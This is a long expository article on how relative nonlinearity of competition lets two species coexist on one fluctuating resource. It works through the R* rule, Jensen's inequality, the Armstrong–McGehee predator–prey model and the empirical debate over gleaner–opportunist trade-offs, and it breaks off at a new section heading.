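# Relative nonlinearity of competition as a mechanism of coexistence

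## Competitive exclusion and how fluctuating resources can break it

Relative nonlinearity of competition can let two species coexist indefinitely on one shared resource, where simpler theory predicts that one will drive the other out. It works only if the amount of resource fluctuates. Some species make good use of a glut and others do not, so the same fluctuations can hurt one species and leave the other unharmed. Under certain conditions, this difference lets both persist.

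The idea of relative nonlinearity comes from community ecology, the study of how species that live together affect one another's numbers. Ecologists developed it as an exception to the older competitive exclusion principle, under which two species cannot both persist on a single resource.

### Volterra's argument and the R* rule

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra published a mathematical version of the principle in 1928. Volterra gave each species a growth curve, meaning its per-capita growth rate (births minus deaths) as a function of the amount of resource available. In this model every growth curve is a straight line:

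growth rate = bR − m

Here R is the amount of resource, b is the growth that each unit of resource adds, and m is the rate at which the population would shrink with no resource. The competitors use up the resource, so less remains when there are more of them.

A species with this growth curve holds steady at only one resource level, R = m/b, which ecologists call its R*, or resource requirement. Suppose two species of ladybird hunt the same aphid, one with an R* of 10 aphids per plant and the other with an R* of 20. While there are more than 10 aphids per plant, the first species keeps multiplying and eating. Once it has brought the aphids below 20, the second species starts to decline and continues to decline until it dies out. Volterra proved that with any number of species, the one with the lowest m/b survives and the rest die out. Ecologists call this the R* rule and usually credit it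 to David Tilman, who set it out in 1982.

Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, list the assumptions behind the proof. Population density alone describes each species, so age and physiological state do not matter. The competitors affect one another only through the resource. Space is uniform, and every particle of food is equally good. External conditions are constant, and effects occur without time lags. Coexistence often becomes possible when one of these assumptions fails. For instance, two predators can coexist on one prey species if they eat it at different stages of its life.

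Volterra also assumed that growth rates increase linearly with the resource. Armstrong and McGehee proved that his result holds for growth curves of any rising shape if the amount of resource depends only on how many competitors are present at that moment. The resource settles at a constant level, and only the species with the lowest R* survives. Nonlinear growth curves can prevent this exclusion only if the resource keeps fluctuating.

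### The puzzle of the plankton

The best-known challenge to the exclusion principle is the diversity of phytoplankton, the microscopic plants that drift in lakes and oceans. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species can live together when they all need much the same nutrients. Turbulence mixes the upper water and leaves few separate places to live. Enrichment experiments had shown that nutrients are very scarce there, at least in summer, so competition ought to be severe. Hutchinson doubted that differences in light, mutual help between species and selective predators could explain communities of tens of species.

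Hutchinson proposed that plankton species coexist because their environment changes before competition can finish. Plankton have generations of days or weeks, so one species takes about as long to replace another as the season takes to change. Bacteria in steady conditions may finish competing before their environment changes, while birds and mammals replace one another so slowly that each species has to cope with the full range of conditions anyway. Hutchinson also saw a difficulty with this explanation. If chance and change govern the community, species should often die out by accident, yet fossil diatoms in the sediments of Linsley Pond showed the same dominant species coexisting for very long periods.

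There is a deeper problem, which is that fluctuation by itself need not even slow exclusion down. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, demonstrate this with two species whose growth curves are straight lines. Divide each species' growth rate by its own b, then subtract one from the other:

(R − m₁/b₁) − (R − m₂/b₂) = m₂/b₂ − m₁/b₁

The resource level R has dropped out, so the rate at which one species gains on the other is set by the difference between their R* values. That rate is the same whether the resource is abundant, scarce or alternating between the two. *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* (2018) proves that exclusion also occurs when the environment varies randomly as white noise (shocks that are independent of earlier ones), provided growth rates are linear in R. Coexistence becomes possible when growth rates are nonlinear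 in R.

### Gleaners, opportunists and invaders

Real growth curves usually bend. A ladybird needs time to catch and eat each aphid, so beyond some density extra aphids add almost nothing to its growth. A growth curve that flattens like this is called a saturating response. Armstrong and McGehee consider it much more realistic than a straight line, because a straight line implies that growth never stops rising as food increases.

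Competitors whose growth rates curve differently in response to a resource often fall into two types, gleaners and opportunists. A gleaner does better when the resource is scarce, but its growth rate levels off early. For example, a gleaner ladybird species might survive on 10 aphids per plant but grow hardly any faster at 100 than at 40. An opportunist needs more of the resource to maintain its population but benefits more when the resource is abundant. An opportunist ladybird species might need 20 aphids per plant but outgrow the gleaner at 100. In the worked example in *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (2022), the gleaner excludes the opportunist when the resource level is constant, but fluctuations harm the gleaner more.

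To find out whether two such species can coexist, ecologists imagine each in turn as rare. The common, established species is called the resident, and the rare one is called the invader. For example, a handful of opportunist ladybirds might be released into a field full of gleaners. The invader's long-run average growth rate, while the resident sets the resource level, is its invasion growth rate. If the opportunists increase by 2 per cent a week, averaged over many good and bad weeks, their invasion growth rate is about 0.02 per week. When both species have positive invasion growth rates, each can recover from rarity, and ecologists normally conclude that the two will coexist.

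Mutual invasion is a good guide to coexistence, but Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, point out that it is neither necessary nor sufficient in general. For example, a successful invader can change conditions so much that the resident later recovers and eliminates it. Mathematicians have proved coexistence directly for two predators on one prey species, the simplest case of relative nonlinearity.

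The competitive gap is one competitor's advantage at constant resource levels, which for the ladybirds is a difference of 10 aphids per plant in R*. An equalizing effect narrows that gap without favouring whichever species is rare. For example, a parasite that killed a fixed share of the gleaners, however many there were, might raise their R* from 10 to 18. The gleaners would still win, but more slowly. A stabilizing effect helps whichever species is rare, as a parasite would if it spread best through the more common ladybird. Chesson (2000) argues in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* that stable coexistence always requires stabilization, and that equalizing effects contribute by narrowing the gap that stabilization has to overcome.

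### The two requirements

Relative nonlinearity keeps two competitors together only when both of these conditions hold:

- Their growth curves differ in curvature.
- Each competitor, when common, changes the fluctuations in a way that favours the other.

The ladybird example shows why a difference in curvature is not enough for coexistence. Suppose the opportunist's growth curve is a straight line. Its losses in lean weeks and gains in rich weeks cancel, so it needs an average of 20 aphids per plant whether or not the number varies. The gleaner's curve saturates, so by Jensen's inequality it loses more in lean weeks than it gains in rich ones. It therefore needs a higher average when aphid numbers fluctuate. Suppose swings of a certain size raise that average from 10 to 30. A resident neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so it holds the average at the level it needs.

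Now suppose the fluctuations are the same whichever ladybird is common. When gleaners are common, the average is 30 and the opportunist needs only 20, so it spreads. When opportunists are common, the average is 20 and the gleaner needs 30, so it dies out. The fluctuations have reversed the outcome of the competition. If milder fluctuations had raised the gleaner's requirement only to 15, the gleaner would still have won. Whatever the size of the fluctuations, only one species survives unless the two requirements are exactly equal.

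The outcome is different if the gleaners cause the swings and the opportunists calm them. A field of gleaners has an average of 30 aphids per plant, and opportunists can invade it. A field of opportunists has a steady 20. Gleaners need only their original 10 when aphid numbers are steady, so they can invade it. Each species therefore recovers when rare. If instead the opportunists caused the swings and the gleaners calmed them, each species would keep the other out, and whichever arrived first would keep the field.

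For two species to coexist this way, the one that benefits from variation must, when common, reduce it more than its competitor does. The ecologist Richard Levins described this in 1979 as "consuming the variance". The University of Helsinki lecture notes *More competitors than resources* explain it in terms of the exclusion principle. The resource's variation behaves much like a second resource alongside its average, so the two species have two things to divide.

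Relative nonlinearity is easy to confuse with the storage effect, another mechanism that depends on fluctuations. In the storage effect, competitors do well in different environmental conditions, and the common species faces the most competition when conditions favor it. Barabás and colleagues give the example of two bird species that compete for nest sites, one suited to the wet season and the other to the dry. Relative nonlinearity does not require competitors to do well at different times. Both ladybirds do best when aphids are abundant, and they differ only in how much they gain.

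### From Koch's simulation to Chesson's framework

A. L. Koch published a computer simulation in 1974 that gave the first sign that competitors could avoid exclusion through fluctuations they generate themselves. Two predators with saturating responses fed on one prey species in a uniform, constant environment, and both persisted in what looked like a repeating cycle. In *Coexistence of Two Competitors on One Resource*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) identified the two restrictions of Volterra's that Koch had dropped. The growth curves were no longer straight, and the prey reproduced at its own pace, so its abundance was no longer a simple function of current predator numbers. They also announced a rigorous proof that such coexistence is possible, which they published in full in 1977. Zicarelli had meanwhile extended the proof to any number of species on one living resource. By 1980, Armstrong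 and McGehee had concluded that the exclusion principle applies in general only to coexistence at fixed densities.

Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman (1978), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Competing Predators*, worked out when two saturating predators can share a prey. They too found coexistence only in cycles, and only when the predator that reaches half its maximum feeding rate at the lower prey density also has the lower ratio of births to deaths. This is the trade-off between gleaner and opportunist. The gleaner wins if the environment can support too few prey, and the opportunist wins if it can support too many. The range of prey capacities that allows coexistence widens as the predators' half-saturation points move further apart.

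Abrams and Holt (2002), in *The Impact of Consumer–Resource Cycles on the Coexistence of Competing Consumers*, credit Koch, Armstrong and McGehee, and Hsu and colleagues with describing the mechanism independently, although the 1976 letter starts from Koch's simulation. All of them studied cycles that the competitors generate themselves. Levins's variance-based account was more general, and Chesson (1994), in *Multispecies Competition in Variable Environments*, built a framework that covers many models. It divides an invasion growth rate into parts and assigns each part to a mechanism. One of these mechanisms, which Chesson called relative nonlinearity, includes the cycling predators as a special case. The framework also allows for external fluctuations, such as seasonal run-off into a lake.

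### The steps of the test

The two requirements and Chesson's division of the invasion growth rate lead to a test for any pair of competitors on a shared resource:

1. Compare the two growth curves, and see whether they differ in curvature over the range of resource levels that actually occurs.
2. Check whether the competitors create the fluctuation, and whether it grows or fades as one replaces the other.
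3. Identify fluctuations imposed from outside, and ask whether either competitor, when common, dampens or amplifies them.
4. Calculate what the mechanism contributes to each invasion growth rate, a quantity that ecologists write as Delta N.
5. Compare that contribution with the competitive gap, since a real effect may still be too small to save the weaker competitor.

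## Step one: compare the two growth curves

The first step needs only a graph of both competitors' growth curves, with the amount of resource on the horizontal axis and per-capita growth on the vertical axis. The vertical axis extends below zero to show when populations shrink.

For microbes, biologists usually start from the Monod equation. With deaths subtracted, as in *Microbial resource utilization traits and trade-offs*, it reads:

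net growth = μR/(R + K) − m

Here μ is the maximum growth rate before deaths and m is the death rate. K is the half-saturation constant, the resource level at which growth before deaths reaches half its maximum. The curve starts at −m when there is no resource, crosses zero at R* = mK/(μ − m), and levels off at μ − m. Microbiologists use the same curve to describe oligotrophs and copiotrophs, their version of gleaners and opportunists. According to *Ecology theory disentangles microbial dichotomies* (2023), copiotrophs have a higher maximum growth rate but need more of the limiting nutrient to reach it.

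Take two species with these growth curves (step two introduces the model that the numbers come from):

species 1: 0.15R/(R + 50) − 0.1

species 2: 0.00099R − 0.11

Species 1, the gleaner, has a growth rate of zero at R = 100, and its growth rate never exceeds 0.05 however much resource there is. The growth rate of species 2, the opportunist, crosses zero near R = 111 and rises linearly with R without leveling off. The two curves cross near R = 116. Species 1 has the higher growth rate below that level, and species 2 has the higher growth rate above it.

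### What fluctuation does to average growth

At a constant resource level of R = 105, species 1 grows slowly and species 2 declines. If R is instead 5 half the time and 205 the other half, its mean is still 105.

| Resource level | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 105 | +0.0016 | −0.0061 |
| 5 | −0.0864 | −0.1051 |
| 205 | +0.0206 | +0.0930 |
| Average of 5 and 205 | −0.0329 | −0.0061 |

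The ranking has reversed because species 2 does exactly as well as before, while species 1 has fallen from slight growth to a decline of about 0.033. The glut at 205 hardly helps species 1, whose growth curve is nearly flat there, but the shortage at 5 greatly reduces its growth.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen published in 1906. If you draw a straight line between the points on a growth curve at R = 5 and R = 205, the height of the line at its midpoint is the average growth rate. If the curve bends downwards, as a saturating response does, the line lies below the curve, so average growth is lower than growth at the average resource level. If the curve bends upwards, the line lies above it, so fluctuation increases average growth. If the curve is straight, the two coincide and fluctuation makes no difference.

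A standard approximation gives the size of the effect:

average growth ≈ g(mean R) + ½ g″(mean R) × variance of R

The second derivative g″ measures how sharply the growth curve g bends, and is negative for a saturating response. The formula approximates the growth curve with a parabola that has the same height, slope and bend at the mean. Averaging over the fluctuations removes the slope term, because deviations above and below the mean cancel, and leaves a bend term proportional to the variance, which is the average squared deviation.

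For species 1, g″ at R = 105 is about −0.00000403, and the variance is 100² = 10,000. Half their product is −0.0201, so the approximation puts average growth at 0.0016 − 0.0201 = −0.0185. The true average is −0.0329. The approximation gets the ranking right but captures only 58 per cent of the loss, because the parabola fits the curve poorly far from the mean. At R = 5, the parabola gives a growth rate of −0.050, while the curve gives −0.086.

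The approximation is much more accurate when the swings are smaller. If the resource alternates between 85 and 125, it captures 98 per cent of the loss. The ranking of the two species reverses once the swings exceed about 57 on either side of the mean, whereas the approximation gives 62. The error matters because, as *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* notes, most of the theory for randomly varying environments assumes that fluctuations are small. When they are large, it is safer to average the growth curve itself over the resource levels that occur.

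The range of those levels matters as much as the shape of the curve. If the resource only varied between 100 and 110, species 1's curve would be almost straight over that range, so the species would lose only about 0.00005. That is negligible compared with its lead of 0.0077 over species 2.

### The dominance test

Both species decline on average when the resource alternates between 5 and 205, so neither could persist. As their numbers fell, they would eat less and the resource would recover. A resident that persists must have a long-run average growth rate of zero.

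The proof is short. If N is the size of the resident population, its per-capita growth rate is the rate of change of the logarithm of N. Over a period of length T, therefore:

average growth rate = [ln N(T) − ln N(0)] / T

If a population neither dies out nor grows without limit, the numerator of this fraction stays bounded, so the fraction approaches zero as T grows.

A rival cannot invade if its growth curve is lower than the resident's at every resource level that occurs. The rival experiences the same sequence of levels and grows more slowly at each, so its average growth rate is below the resident's. The resident's average is zero, so the rival's is negative. This holds whatever the size, timing or cause of the fluctuations. If one curve lies below the other over the whole range, the test for relative nonlinearity can stop here.

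Larger phytoplankton cells appear to fail in this way. *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans* reports that larger cells have slower maximum growth and higher half-saturation constants. If death rates are equal, their growth curves lie below those of smaller cells at every nutrient level, so nutrient fluctuations alone cannot prevent their exclusion. Where large and small cells persist together, some other factor must favor the large cells.

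Species 2 can invade when species 1 is the resident and the resource alternates between 50 and 250. Species 1's growth rate is −0.025 in the lean half and +0.025 in the rich half, so it averages zero, while species 2's averages +0.0385. The fluctuation raises the mean resource level that species 1 needs from 100 to 150, well above the 111 that species 2 needs.

*The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* proves that coexistence is possible in a model where random shocks to a species with a saturating response raise the average resource level. A second species with a straight growth curve can live on the extra resource. Its death rate has to fall within a certain interval, because the second species cannot invade if the rate is too high, and the first cannot invade if it is too low.

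Comparing R* values does not replace comparing the whole curves. Species 2 has the higher R*, yet it outgrows species 1 at every resource level above 116. The curves can also cross where both populations are shrinking, which is easy to miss on a graph that starts at zero growth. Yamamichi and Letten (2022), in *Extending the gleaner–opportunist trade-off*, simulated a species with both the lower R* and the higher maximum growth rate, which makes it both a gleaner and an opportunist by the usual definitions. Its rival declined more slowly when the resource had almost run out, and the two coexisted. In another simulation, the curves crossed twice. One species had the higher growth rate at very low and very high resource levels, the other had the higher rate in between, and both persisted.

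The dominance test assumes that growth depends only on the current level of the shared resource. This assumption fails for algae that store nutrients, because their growth also depends on what they took up earlier. It also fails when shocks affect one population more than the other. *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* shows that white noise acting directly on a population has the same effect as raising its death rate by half the variance of the noise, which can be enough to change which species wins.

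When growth curves change with the environment, two species can coexist even if one has the lower R* in every environment. The same work describes two environments in which species A has the lower R*, at 3 against 3.5 in the first and 0.1 against 0.2 in the second. Species A would exclude species B in either one alone, but both species persist when conditions switch at random between the two. This happens because species B grows faster in the second environment whenever the resource is above 0.3. The first environment leaves the resource near 3, so species B has the advantage just after each switch to the second. If species B grew more slowly than species A at every resource level in both environments, the dominance test would still rule it out.

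### Straight lines and rescaled curves

Barabás and colleagues showed that relative nonlinearity cannot operate when both growth curves are straight, because the species with the lower R* wins whether or not the resource fluctuates. Straight curves can still cross, so one species can grow faster when the resource is scarce and the other when it is plentiful. Yamamichi and Letten stress that this gleaner–opportunist trade-off is therefore not sufficient for coexistence.

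The same limit applies to Lotka–Volterra models, the most familiar equations for interacting species, in which each species' per-capita growth rate is a linear function of all the species' population sizes. Ramirez Osorio (2026), in *Coexistence and extinction in stochastic Lotka–Volterra systems with Volterra–Lyapunov stable interactions*, states that this form "rules out relative nonlinearity". Because the function is linear, Jensen's inequality holds as an equality, and long-run growth rates depend only on average population sizes. Fitting a Lotka–Volterra model to field data therefore cannot reveal relative nonlinearity, however strong it is.

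Noise can still determine which species survive in such a model. Ramirez Osorio gives the example of a top predator that eats two other species, one of which eats the other. With little noise, the predator is so common that the middle species dies out. Moderate noise acting on the predator alone reduces its numbers, and all three persist. With too much noise, the predator dies out. So the survival of a species only because conditions fluctuate is not in itself evidence of relative nonlinearity.

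Curved growth rates can fail for a similar reason. Imagine a competitor of species 1 that gains twice as much from the resource at every level but has slightly more than twice the death rate:

0.30R/(R + 50) − 0.21

This competitor's growth rate is always exactly twice that of species 1, minus 0.01. When species 1 is resident and its growth rate averages zero, the competitor's averages −0.01 under any fluctuations. The competitor looks like a typical opportunist because its R* is 117 against 100, its maximum net growth is 0.09 against 0.05, and its curve bends twice as sharply. But doubling a curve and shifting it down creates no relative nonlinearity, so fluctuations can't help this competitor invade.

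Two Monod species therefore need different half-saturation constants for relative nonlinearity to help either of them. Hsu and colleagues likewise found that coexistence becomes easier as predators' half-saturation constants move apart. This requirement also means that a trade-off between R* and maximum growth, which is how ecologists usually define gleaners and opportunists, is weaker evidence for relative nonlinearity than it seems.

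### Do real organisms show the trade-off?

Ecologists disagree about how common gleaners and opportunists are in nature. *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner-exploiter trade-off* (Kiørboe and Thomas, 2020) looked for them in data on more than 500 species, from single-celled flagellates to large mammals. It compared each species' maximum clearance rate, which describes how quickly an organism gathers food when food is scarce, with its maximum ingestion rate, which describes how quickly it eats when food is abundant. If there were a trade-off, species with a high rate on one measure should have had a low rate on the other.

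Kiørboe and Thomas found instead that species good at one tended to be good at both, and this held within every subgroup they examined. Correcting for body mass weakened the relationship but did not reverse it. They concluded that species range from slow to fast in their general pace of life, and suggested that a trade-off between growing quickly and avoiding predators might explain the range. In a University of Geneva (2020) press release, Thomas said that textbooks teach the gleaner–opportunist trade-off although there is little experimental evidence for it.

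Letten and Yamamichi replied in 2021, in *Gleaning, fast and slow*, that coexistence depends on how fast populations grow, so feeding rates are the wrong thing to compare. Growth also depends on how efficiently an organism turns food into offspring and on how fast it dies. Consider a fast-living competitor of species 1 with this growth curve:

0.5R/(R + 150) − 0.21

If the first term reflects feeding, this competitor eats more than species 1 at every food level, as Kiørboe and Thomas would expect of a fast species. Its losses are also about twice as high, so its R* is 109, compared with 100 for species 1, and it is outcompeted when the resource level is constant. When the resource alternates between 50 and 250, species 1 breaks even, while the fast competitor's average growth rate is about +0.009, so it can invade. A slow–fast range in feeding is therefore compatible with relative nonlinearity.

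The half-saturation constant supports the same conclusion. For a feeding curve of the Monod shape, it equals the maximum ingestion rate divided by the maximum clearance rate. Two species can differ widely in that ratio even if one has higher values for both rates, so we can't tell from the pattern across 500 species how many pairs have suitably different curves. But the reply does not establish that real fast feeders have the high losses that would make them opportunists, which would require measurements of growth.

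Some measurements of growth do support a trade-off. *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* compared populations of algae and found that those with a higher R* also had a higher maximum growth rate, whether light, nitrogen or phosphorus was limiting. The relationship was loose, with R* accounting for about 30 per cent of the variation in maximum growth rate for nitrogen, but only 11 per cent for light and 13 per cent for phosphorus.

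*Environmental fluctuations reshape an unexpected diversity-disturbance relationship in a microbial community* provides evidence closer to what relative nonlinearity requires, because it measured saturation directly. The researchers grew bacteria from their experimental communities in different dilutions of nutrient broth. Growth levelled off at concentrations relevant to their experiments, and no species combined fast growth with a low half-saturation constant. They could not fit growth curves for single amino acids because the bacteria grew too little on them.

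*Trait trade-offs in phagotrophic microalgae*, a later review, however, found no clear evidence of trade-offs among single-celled plankton, mainly those that both photosynthesize and eat, except possibly among ciliates. It covered many kinds of trade-offs, so its findings apply only indirectly to gleaners and opportunists.

A year after defending the trade-off, Yamamichi and Letten described a "dearth" of evidence for or against it. They attributed this to the difficulty of measuring population growth at many resource levels, which is slow even for microbes and often impractical for long-lived plants and animals. Since no general pattern can replace those measurements, ecologists have to draw the curves separately for each pair of competitors, as they have done for some yeasts.

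## Step two: check whether the competitors create the fluctuation

The two growth curves in step one come from a model that Armstrong and McGehee published in 1980. It describes two predators that share one prey species in a constant environment with no chance events. One of the predators makes prey numbers rise and fall. Step two is to check whether a real pair of competitors also causes fluctuations, and whether these fade as one competitor replaces the other.

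### The Armstrong–McGehee model

The resource is a living prey population, R, which renews itself by breeding. Without predators it grows logistically, which means that it multiplies fastest per head when rare, slows as it becomes crowded, and stops at a carrying capacity K. Two consumers, with population sizes x₁ and x₂, eat it:

dx₁/dt = x₁[c₁η₁R/(R + F) − m₁]

dx₂/dt = x₂[c₂η₂R − m₂]

dR/dt = R[r(1 − R/K) − η₁x₁/(R + F) − η₂x₂]

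The first two equations are the growth curves from step one, each multiplied by the size of the population. In the third, the prey's growth slows with crowding and with the deaths that each consumer causes. Armstrong and McGehee used these values, in arbitrary units:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Prey's maximum per-capita growth rate | 0.1 |
| K | Prey's carrying capacity | 300 |
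| η₁ | Most prey that one member of consumer 1 can eat per unit of time | 0.5 |
| F | Prey level at which consumer 1 eats half that much | 50 |
| η₂ | Fraction of the prey that one member of consumer 2 eats per unit of time | 0.003 |
| c₁, c₂ | New consumers produced per prey eaten | 0.3, 0.33 |
| m₁, m₂ | Consumers' death rates | 0.1, 0.11 |

Consumer 1 is the gleaner and consumer 2 is the opportunist. At 100 prey, they eat at similar rates, 0.33 and 0.30 prey per consumer. At 300 prey, consumer 1 eats 0.43 and consumer 2 eats 0.90. Armstrong and McGehee gave consumer 2 a linear response only to simplify the explanation.

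### The two invasions

Suppose first that consumer 2 is the resident. It holds steady when c₂η₂R = m₂, so it keeps the prey at 0.11/0.00099 = 111 (the 1980 paper rounds this to 110), with a population of about 21. The system returns to this balance from any starting numbers. If a few members of consumer 1 arrive, their growth rate is

0.15 × 111/(111 + 50) − 0.1 = +0.0034

so they double about every 200 units of time. Consumer 1 can invade because its R* is only 100, which is below the level that consumer 2 maintains.

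Now suppose that consumer 1 is the resident. It would hold steady at exactly 100 prey, with a population of 20. Consumer 2 would then shrink at a rate of 0.011 and could not invade. But this balance is unstable, and consumer 1 and the prey go into a repeating cycle. Consumer 2's growth curve is a straight line, so its average growth rate over a whole cycle depends only on the average amount of prey:

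average growth of consumer 2 = c₂η₂ × (mean R) − m₂

This is positive when mean R is greater than m₂/(c₂η₂), which is R₂*. Combining the two invasions gives the condition for each consumer to increase when rare:

R₁* < R₂* < mean R when consumer 1 is resident

Consumer 1 can invade consumer 2 if the left-hand inequality holds, and consumer 2 can invade consumer 1 if the right-hand one holds. No simple formula gives mean R, so the upper limit has to be found by simulation (step five covers the width of the interval). The 1980 values satisfy both inequalities. Armstrong and McGehee simulated consumer 1 and the prey alone for 194 time units, then added 0.01 of consumer 2. Consumer 2 readily invaded, and all three populations settled into what looked like a repeating cycle. Adding a little of consumer 1 to consumer 2's steady state led to the same cycle.

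### Why consumer 1 causes cycles

Prey that face consumer 1 are safer in a crowd. Each predator can eat only so many, so when there are more prey, each one is less likely to be eaten. Take the balance of 100 prey and 20 predators, and change the number of prey slightly while keeping the predators at 20:

| Prey | Growth before predation | Deaths from predation | Net growth per head |
|---|---|---|---|
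| 80 | 0.0733 | 0.0769 | −0.0036 |
| 100 | 0.0667 | 0.0667 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.0600 | 0.0588 | +0.0012 |

If the prey rise to 120, crowding slows their breeding, but predation falls by more, so they keep rising. Consumer 1 then multiplies on the extra food until it is numerous enough to push the prey back down. The prey fall past the balance point, the predators starve, and the cycle begins again. Near the balance point, each swing takes about 134 units of time and is about twice as large as the one before. The swings eventually stop growing and settle into a cycle of fixed size. *Hybrid Bifurcations* (2023) notes that for a predator and prey of this kind, the cycle attracts every starting point except the balance point itself.

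Consumer 2 has the opposite effect. Each of its members eats a fixed fraction of the prey, so a prey animal's risk of being eaten doesn't depend on how many other prey there are. Extra prey only increase crowding, which slows the prey population's growth. After a disturbance, each swing is about a quarter the size of the one before.

A short calculation shows when a saturating consumer will cause cycles. Extra prey raise the prey's growth rate if the fall in predation outweighs the extra crowding:

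η₁x₁/(R + F)² > r/K

At the balance point, predation exactly cancels the prey's own growth, so η₁x₁/(R + F) = r(1 − R/K). Substituting this into the inequality and setting R to R₁* gives

2R₁* + F < K

For consumer 1, the left-hand side is 250 and K is 300, so the consumer and its prey cycle. If the environment could support only 240 prey, the same consumer would hold them steady at 100. Cycles are most likely when a consumer can live on few prey, it saturates at low prey density, and its prey could become very abundant without it.

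### Why coexistence needs both curvature and cycles

Consumer 2 needs the average prey level to be higher than the level consumer 1 needs in constant conditions. The cycle raises the average because, as step one showed, a species with a saturating response needs more of the resource on average when the resource fluctuates.

Mean R would be exactly 100 if consumer 1's growth curve were straight, however much the prey fluctuated, or if the curve were bent but the prey stayed constant. In both cases consumer 2 would die out, because it needs a mean R of 111.

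The cycles must also be large enough. If the prey alternated between two levels, those levels would have to be at least 42 above and below the mean to raise consumer 1's average requirement from 100 to 111, the level consumer 2 needs to invade.

After consumer 2 invades, it spreads while the average prey level is above 111, and the cycle shrinks as consumer 2 replaces consumer 1. When both persist, each has an average growth rate of zero. The average prey level must then be exactly 111, and the fluctuations must be just large enough for consumer 1 to need 111 as well. If the cycle grew beyond that size, consumer 1 would lose ground to consumer 2. If it shrank below that size, consumer 1 would gain and the cycle would grow again.

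### From simulation to proof

Koch's 1974 simulation of two saturating predators could not rule out a very slow decline, and showing that each predator can invade when the other is established does not rule it out either. Armstrong and McGehee give the example of three competitors that Robert May and Warren Leonard described in 1975. Whenever one of the three is missing, one of the other two excludes its rival, and the missing species can then invade. Each species can always recover from rarity, but the three take turns dominating in ever wider swings, and each comes closer to extinction every time. In principle, two predators could similarly alternate between consumer 1's cycle and consumer 2's steady state, with consumer 2 falling to a lower minimum on every round.

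McGehee and Armstrong (1977) proved in *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion* that two predators can avoid this. They constructed a set of population sizes that the system can enter but never leave, and in which all three populations stay above some minimum. The set is shaped like a solid ring, so the populations can keep circling inside it without settling at constant sizes.

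They built the example in stages, starting with two identical consumers. First they changed the shape of consumer 1's feeding curve slightly, so that its equilibrium with the prey became unstable. They then adjusted the prey's growth so that consumer 2, on its own, kept prey numbers within a narrower range than consumer 1 did. Finally, they made consumer 1 a slightly worse feeder at the extreme prey levels its wide swings produce, and consumer 2 a slightly worse feeder within its narrow range. As a result, each consumer does worse in the conditions it creates, and the rare one always gains.

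The theorem proves that such systems exist, but it does not cover every pair of predators with suitable-looking curves. It also did not show whether the populations inside the ring settle into a regular cycle. For the 1980 model, Abrams and Holt treat mutual invasion as sufficient for coexistence, and found no exceptions when they simulated a range of related models.

Ruan, Ardito and colleagues (2007), in *Coexistence in competition models with density-dependent mortality*, note that the model predicts coexistence from suitable starting densities but cannot guarantee it from all of them. For example, if the system sat exactly at the balance of 100 prey and 20 predators, a few members of consumer 2 would die out before any cycle could help them. In practice, small disturbances would start the cycle.

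### What remains impossible

Two consumers can't coexist at constant population sizes on one resource if they affect each other only through it. Both growth rates would have to be zero at the same resource level, which requires R₁* and R₂* to be exactly equal. Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins called such a coincidence "infinitely unlikely" in 1964. Robert Whittaker and Simon Levin objected in 1976 that evolution might push competitors towards it.

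McGehee and Armstrong proved the stronger result that the balance would not be stable even if R₁* and R₂* were exactly equal. A stable balance would shift only slightly after a small change in conditions, but the slightest change in one consumer's death rate makes R₁* and R₂* unequal, and then there is no balance with both consumers present. The proof covers any n species that depend on fewer than n resources. It does not require straight growth curves, so curvature alone never permits coexistence at fixed densities.

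The proof also applies when the species depend on fewer than n "limiting factors", Levin's 1970 term for anything that controls growth, such as space, light or predators. Levin had argued that n species could never coexist on fewer than n factors, even if their populations fluctuated. In their 1976 letter, Armstrong and McGehee showed that this argument relies on linear growth rates. Their example has three species, two predators and one prey, but only two quantities determine all three growth rates: the number of prey and the prey's growth rate.

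Consumers of one resource can coexist at constant densities if one of them also limits its own growth. Ruan and colleagues simulated two predators with saturating feeding rates, one of which excluded the other. They then made the stronger predator's death rate rise with its own numbers, as it might if crowded animals fought or ate one another. Both predators and their prey settled at constant densities. *Intraspecific predator interference promotes biodiversity in ecosystems* describes a model in which several consumers share one resource because members of the same species interfere with one another. If two competitors for one resource coexist at steady densities in the field, self-limitation or a second resource is a better explanation than relative nonlinearity.

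### Two saturating consumers

The model's calm, linear consumer 2 is unrealistic, so it matters whether the mechanism works when both consumers saturate. Church, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators*, proved that it does for two predators with these growth curves:

predator 1: R/(R + 10) − 0.8

predator 2: R/(R + 41) − 0.5

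Predator 1 needs 40 prey and predator 2 needs 41, but predator 2 has a higher maximum growth rate (0.5 versus 0.2). Church and colleagues varied the prey's carrying capacity and found a stable cycle containing both predators at every value between about 93 and 126. Predator 2 disappears from the cycle at the lower end of that range, and predator 1 disappears at the upper end. They used a computer to check the necessary inequalities, with strict bounds on rounding errors. Their result settled a question that Geoffrey Butler and Paul Waltman posed in 1981. Earlier proofs had covered only special cases, such as predators with almost equal requirements or prey that grow extremely fast.

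The cycling condition helps explain the two limits. Predator 1 causes cycles on its own once the carrying capacity exceeds 2 × 40 + 10 = 90, and predator 2 does so once it exceeds 2 × 41 + 41 = 123. Below 90, the populations don't fluctuate and predator 1 wins. Just above 90, the cycles are too small to offset predator 2's higher requirement. From 93 to 123, predator 1 causes cycles and predator 2 dampens them, as in the 1980 model. Between 123 and 126, each predator would cycle if alone with the prey, but they still coexist. Above 126, predator 2's own cycles are large enough to keep predator 1 out.

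Coexistence therefore requires the opportunist to keep fluctuations small enough for the gleaner to return, but not to eliminate them. Seeing cycles with either predator alone doesn't show that the mechanism has failed. An observer would need to compare the sizes of the cycles.

### Which resources can cycle

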